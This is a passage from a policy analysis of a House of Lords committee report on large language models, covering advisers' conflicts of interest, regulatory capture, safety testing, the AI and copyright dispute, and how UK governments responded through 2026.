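The list supports what the committee said about Hogarth's motives. Anthropic builds closed models and Stability AI wanted a policy that favoured open ones, so it is hard to think of a policy change that would have suited the whole portfolio. But the list shows why disclosure mattered. Brooks sat beside Hogarth at that first hearing and welcomed his appointment. When Stowell asked Hogarth about his conflicts, he named no companies, so his answer did not reveal that he had invested in Brooks's employer.

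Stowell wrote to Munby once more, on 29 October 2024. UK Parliament's list of correspondence gives the letter's date and recipient but not its subject. Her two earlier letters to Munby in the inquiry were about Hogarth, so this one may have been too, but that is a guess.

### The remedies and the problem with testing

Besides an explicit competition objective, the committee wanted ministers to protect low-risk open developers from rules that would stifle them. It asked DSIT and the regulators to measure how new policies affected competition, consult on technical standards and have people argue against proposals before adopting them. It also wanted the government to describe its measures on conflicts of interest in senior AI appointments and confirm publicly within six months that they were complete. These precautions take little effort and are worthwhile even if no regulatory capture has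 occurred.

The mandatory safety tests that the committee wanted could work against small companies. If testing one model cost $1 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a model like GPT-4, using Brooks's figure of $100 million, but would double the cost of a model that took $1 million to build. Large companies had led many of the calls for testing. The committee printed DSIT figures showing that the UK had about 3,170 AI companies, of which 88% were small or very small.

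The committee wanted to test only high-risk, high-impact models and said that the criteria must not create "undue market barriers", particularly for open developers. This would spare most small companies, but not necessarily a small team that had adapted a powerful open model, if the law defined high risk by what a model can do. Exempting all open models would be worse, because they cannot be recalled once released. The state could reduce the burden on small developers by running and paying for the tests itself, but it would need the kind of experts the Institute was hiring.

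### The government's answer

The government responded to seven of the committee's findings and recommendations, on competition, regulatory capture and conflicts of interest, in three paragraphs. Donelan pointed to a bill that would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over digital markets. She promised that the government would try to avoid harming open-source work with any rules for highly capable models. She said that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare their interests, and that DSIT then dealt with any conflicts under its own process. Computer Weekly reported this as the government's answer on regulatory capture.

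In October 2023, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) asked how the rules on conflicts applied to members of the taskforce other than Hogarth. A duty to declare interests is relevant to that question, but it does not stop an official who owns no shares from depending on a company for everything they know about its product.

Stowell (2024) made a similar objection in her letter of 2 May. She was "disappointed" that the government had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards, and wrote that this "needs to go beyond declaring interests". She repeated the request for an explicit competition objective and asked for structured criticism of new policies from inside and outside government. She wrote that even an unfounded impression of closeness between policymakers and technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

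### Advisers and agreements since 2024

Relations between the government and AI companies have become closer since then. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic to explore opportunities for AI. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions the agreement and sets out the risks of the former prime minister working for the company. Ministers still handle conflicts of interest through recusal. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, the managing partner of the government's fund stays out of decisions involving personal interests, under terms agreed with DSIT's permanent secretary.

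That method failed publicly in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. Officials learned on 31 July that he planned to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed that he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, writing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal. Clifford resigned two days later.

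Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, argued that Clifford's move meant British start-ups would now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asked ministers to publish their assessments and to consider reviewing the rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies.

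The minister (McDonald, 2026) was more open about Clifford than DSIT had been about Hogarth. Within two weeks of the resignation, he set out conditions for Clifford's remaining weeks at ARIA, including a ban on new partnerships with Anthropic and fortnightly reports to the department. He also ordered a review of how his department manages conflicts of interest. This is close to the transparency the Lords committee had recommended, though it came after the row.

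The companies' strongest hold over the government may be their control over access to their models. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Neither the 2025 memorandum nor the company's ties to former advisers had secured that access. A few days earlier, Onwurah had asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

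These events do not prove the capture that Andreessen Horowitz had warned about, in which large companies use fears about safety to obtain rules that keep out competitors, because testing was still voluntary. Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules, which is harder to detect because ministers may have their own reasons for not legislating. To distinguish company influence from ministers' own reasons, investigators would need records of what the companies asked for in private and how policy drafts changed afterwards.

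## How government, Parliament and others responded

DSIT rejected the report on 2 February 2024, the day it came out. "We do not accept this," a spokesperson said, according to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out* (2024). The rest of the statement defended the government's record on AI adoption and safety research, and did not mention copyright or mandatory tests. The department was probably objecting to the charge that ministers had focused too narrowly on safety. Stowell had made that charge more bluntly than the report did, telling ministers not to become distracted by "sci-fi end-of-the world scenarios".

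Four days later Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, published her response to the White Paper consultation and appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Stowell thought the response had a lot in common with the committee's report and asked why the department had rejected the committee's findings. Donelan agreed that the two documents had much in common but said they did not "align perfectly". She had taken from the report that "there needs to be more emphasis on the risks", which is nearly the opposite of its best-known conclusion, though the committee had also asked for better evidence about risk.

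Donelan rejected the claim that the government had put safety ahead of innovation. She called them "two sides of the same coin", arguing that people who are frightened of AI will not use it. When Baroness Harding said that witnesses had told the committee to take nearer-term societal risks more seriously, Donelan called this "the wrong positioning". She said that nobody knew when the other risks would arrive, and that some might be two years or two months away.

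This objection was better than anything in the press statement. The committee wanted ministers to deal with the nearest risks first, but it had also found that nobody had warning indicators for the worst ones. Donelan was less convincing on the near-term risks. Harding asked whether the agencies that counter terrorism, cybercrime and disinformation had bigger budgets because of AI, and Donelan talked about regulators and a £10 million fund for their skills. Harding replied, "Forgive me, but that sounded like no, they do not have more money."

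### The formal reply

Donelan dated her formal reply 17 April 2024, two weeks past the usual two-month target, and the committee published it on 2 May. The reply was much friendlier than the press statement.

| Subject | What the committee wanted | What the government answered |
|---|---|---|
| Law aimed only at LLMs | Not yet | Agreed |
| The most capable models | Mandatory safety tests for the riskiest | Some binding rules would be necessary in time; no commitment to mandatory tests |
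| Signs of catastrophe | A published assessment of warning signs, as an immediate priority | Described its risk register and the AI Safety Institute's research; did not promise the assessment |
| Sovereign LLM | A study of the options | Not suitable at this stage, and perhaps not feasible |
| Regulators | More support and stronger powers | £10 million for skills; a review of gaps in their powers |
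| Legal liability | A review | Legal experts were already working on it |
| Copyright | A clear view on whether the law protects rightsholders | The law's application was in dispute, and the courts should decide the current cases |

On liability, Donelan did more than agree to a review. Early findings suggested that a business using an AI model could be legally responsible for risks that arose while the developer was training it, even though the business could neither understand nor fix them. She thought this might be discouraging companies from adopting AI. This is a good argument for regulating developers, even for people who care only about growth.

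The government rejected a sovereign LLM mainly because the market was changing quickly and the infrastructure would be expensive. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had told the committee in February that it might be better to adapt an existing model for public services. The government said it was working to improve open access models for its own use. That would let it control where a model runs and what happens to the data, at much lower cost than building its own, but it would still depend on someone else to release the next model. Stowell had told Donelan that avoiding reliance on overseas firms was a large part of the reason for considering a sovereign LLM.

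The reply also settled the argument about AI doctoral places that members had first heard at University College London. In February, Donelan assured members that the total would be maintained. In April, she wrote that inflation and higher stipends would reduce the number of students publicly funded through the main training centres, which confirmed the university's account of the public funding. She hoped private money would make up the difference.

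Donelan did not say whether she thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. But she listed loss of control of AI among the subjects the Institute would evaluate, so the committee's advice evidently did not lead the government to drop it.

Stowell replied on 2 May. She began with copyright, which angered her much more than the question of balance. She was pleased that there was more common ground than the department's "initial media comment" had suggested, and welcomed its work on start-ups, computing power and safety tests. But she did not withdraw the criticism about balance, and noted that many of the commercial and research programmes ministers were now citing had been conceived before the shift towards safety.

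### The copyright dispute

Developers usually have to copy text to train a model on it. UK law allows people to copy protected works for text and data mining (analysing large collections for patterns) if the purpose is non-commercial research. Otherwise they generally need a licence or another exception. In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright, proposed allowing commercial mining as well. The committee criticised this proposal in an earlier report on the creative industries. The government dropped the proposal and asked the IPO to help developers and rightsholders agree on a voluntary code.

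Dan Conway, who runs the Publishers Association, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale". He said the outputs of some models showed that developers had used Books3, a database containing pirated books. OpenAI replied that copyright law "does not forbid training" and that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Microsoft argued that copyright doesn't cover ideas, and that everyone should have the right to read and learn from published works.

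The legal question is narrower than these arguments and concerns copying. A finished model contains statistical patterns and may not hold the books, but developers may make at least a temporary copy while collecting and processing the text. Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property specialist at Brunel University London, thought the exceptions for temporary copies were too narrow to cover this. She also rejected the comparison with reading, because the developers' purpose was commercial. Microsoft's point about ideas does not address this copying. OpenAI's claim is evidence that the material is valuable, which is also a reason for developers to pay for it.

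The committee agreed with the rightsholders that using their work commercially without permission or payment was unfair. It was more careful about whether the practice was illegal, and called the application of the law "complex". It wanted the government to publish its own view and, if the IPO's talks had not succeeded by spring 2024, to prepare to settle the matter, by legislation if necessary. Waiting for the courts seemed impractical because Rob Sherman of Meta thought the cases might take "a decade or more".

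The talks had already failed to produce a consensus, as the government announced in its White Paper response of 6 February. Conway had predicted that they would fail unless the government and the companies first acknowledged that copyright applied. Developers have little reason to sign a code that requires a licence if they believe they don't need one.

Developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind preferred an opt-out, which would let them use any work unless its owner objected. Getty Images, a picture agency, replied that copyright requires permission in advance. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, said publishers cannot always tell whether a crawler is collecting pages for a search engine or for AI training, so a publisher that blocks it may lose readers. The committee asked developers to disclose what their crawlers were for and wanted rightsholders to be able to check training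 data, but it did not choose between an opt-out and permission in advance.

In her letter, Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating". She contrasted the AI Safety Institute's budget with a failed series of roundtables, and said that ministers' reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". She also dismissed their explanation that they could not comment during court cases. This was fair, since ministers can promise to clarify a law for the future without telling a judge how to apply the present one. A week later the government told peers it was "far from content" with the position (Hansard, 2024). In her second reply, on 16 May, Donelan accepted that a solution might require "legal clarification of the copyright framework", but did not say what the law should be. The Conservatives lost the general election seven weeks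 later.

Much of the praise for this part of the report came from people who stood to benefit from it. Licensing organisations repeated the committee's warning that the government "cannot sit on its hands", according to Law360's *Ban Copyright Exploitation In AI Models, Lords Urge UK Gov't* (2024). Brunel University's *HoL Communications and Digital Committee* noted that the report had adopted some of Bosher's recommendations. Conway, who had been a witness, called the government's reply "deeply disappointing" in The Bookseller's *PA boss slams government response to Lords AI report* (2024) and wanted compensation for works that developers had already used. techUK, the technology trade body, summarised the recommendations without praising or attacking them. It may have stayed neutral partly because its members disagree about open models. Donelan wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI endorsed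 the government's approach to AI, but both companies would benefit if the government were slow to impose binding rules.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

The House of Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had come to power. Stowell opened by saying the committee's overall assessment looked sound. She wanted better early warning of catastrophes, but said "the greatest danger lies in failing to seize the opportunities". Taken literally, this ranks lost growth above disasters that her committee had said it could not rule out, a comparison the committee never made. She said that France had spent an estimated €7.2 billion on AI since 2018, 60% more than the UK, and criticised Labour for cancelling a supercomputer planned for Edinburgh.

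Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, made the most sustained criticism of its treatment of existential risk. He noted that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs were about this risk, and concluded that the members had not taken it very seriously. The number of paragraphs is weak evidence, because the inquiry was mainly about the next three years. His stronger argument was that the committee hoped concerns would decline, and he was "not happy to rely on hope where existential risk is concerned". He quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had compared precautions against unlikely disasters to fire insurance.

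Lord Griffiths, who had been on the committee, recalled that Michael Wooldridge, its specialist adviser, had urged members at the start to concentrate on the positives while accepting that there were negatives. Griffiths had disagreed. He told peers about Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was no longer developing an atomic bomb, and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Griffiths thought the public needed similar warnings from people working in AI. His account shows that at least one member was uneasy about the approach from the beginning, though it does not prove that Wooldridge's advice changed the findings.

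Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but said AI could still pose a risk of extinction. He wanted guard-rails like those in medicine and defence. His position is compatible with most of the committee's evidence, and it avoids inferring that the risk is exaggerated because it is not imminent.

Other peers were more concerned about growth. Lord Ranger, vice-chair of a parliamentary group on AI, said the AI businesses he had met wanted clear and proportionate rules and were tired of waiting for hints about legislation. Lord Tarassenko, a director of a company that uses AI in healthcare, proposed sovereign medical models trained on linked NHS records. NHS staff would use them for free, while companies and university researchers would pay. He expected the scheme to fund itself within five years but did not estimate the initial cost.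 His case for a sovereign model is more specific than the committee's because it rests on data that overseas developers do not have.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, and said the government would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. But when he addressed mandatory safety tests, he said the existing voluntary model was "the correct one". Perhaps he meant that companies would have new legal duties but would still choose whether to submit models for testing. If so, Labour had not accepted the committee's proposal.

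Vallance quoted opposing views on existential risk without taking a side. Yann LeCun of Meta thought the fears "preposterously ridiculous", while Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger. Vallance said a central team would monitor risks, including whether AI might one day cause "autonomous harm". Monitoring is only a small part of an answer to Strasburger's question about what the government was doing to prevent people from losing control of AI.

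At the end, Stowell gave her own explanation of the committee's scepticism. She said members had learned that the technology industry was in "quite a significant power struggle", and that they had to notice who was behind each message about extinction. Otherwise they might have helped a few companies to concentrate power. This explains the word "exaggerated" better than the report did, but it is an argument about motives, and a commercial motive does not easily explain Hinton's view, since he had resigned from Google to speak freely about the danger.

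### What became of the recommendations

The committee's influence is easiest to see on small matters. It had asked DSIT to publish more about how it managed senior advisers' conflicts of interest, and in the debate Stowell welcomed the department's decision to publish more. The committee probably had some effect, because its request was specific and the department had previously refused. Stowell also said the government had taken up some of the committee's suggestions about the AI risk register, but the government's reply had not credited the committee with any changes.

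The larger policies are much harder to attribute to the report. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower view of safety only partly matches the rebalancing the committee wanted. The work on crime fits its wish for faster action on immediate threats, but the decision on bias does not, because the committee had wanted better safeguards there too.

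Both governments spent money on computing power, but not consistently. The Conservatives made their large commitments in 2023, before the report. Labour cancelled the Edinburgh machine in 2024. Several peers and industry protested, while Vallance told peers that the machine was less relevant to AI than the specialised computers at Bristol and Cambridge, which were due to expand the UK's public AI capacity thirtyfold. Labour revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, with up to £750 million. The committee had called for more computing power in general, but ministers cancelled the machine months after it reported, so its report is unlikely to explain the reversal.

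The Labour government later set up a Sovereign AI fund to support British companies, which may reduce dependence on foreign ones. This differs from the committee's suggestion that the government commission a model for its own use.

Binding rules for advanced models made the least progress. According to Ranger, the science secretary had said that legislation would come in 2025, yet testing was still voluntary in September 2026. That month, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) discussed testing before release as one of the problems with existing protections. Its 20 recommendations included new duties for developers, and ministers had not yet answered them in early October, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). Even if ministers do legislate, it will be difficult to trace the law to the Lords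 report, because Camrose had expected binding requirements before that report came out and Labour had its own manifesto commitment.

Copyright policy changed more, though it first moved away from what the committee had recommended. In late 2024 the Labour government proposed letting developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on its progress, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). In March 2026 the committee, under a new chair, Baroness Keeley, recommended that ministers rule out the opt-out plan and take a "licensing-first" approach, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026).

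The committee had changed its view of the problem since 2024, when Stowell wrote that copyright law needed updating. By 2026 it thought the law was not outdated and the problem was unlicensed use and a lack of transparency, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). Members may have concluded that reopening the law was dangerous for rightsholders while the government favoured an exception for developers.

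On 18 March, twelve days after the committee's new report, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out. Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) quotes Keeley welcoming the change and saying the plan would have been "unworkable". Twelve days was very little time for the report to change the government's position, and ministers already had a legal duty to report. The committee's work since 2024 may have strengthened opposition to the plan, but nobody can separate its effect from that of a long campaign by publishers, musicians and other rightsholders.

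After the opt-out plan was dropped, what should replace it remained unsettled. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose the works used in training. The government replied in August 2026, offering to look at best practice as part of a review. Two and a half years earlier, the committee had asked for a way to check training data.

By then it was also unclear who in government would do the work. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, merged DSIT with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported. In October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to a culture minister that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. Her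 first question in the letter, the committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), was which part of government was now responsible for AI and copyright.
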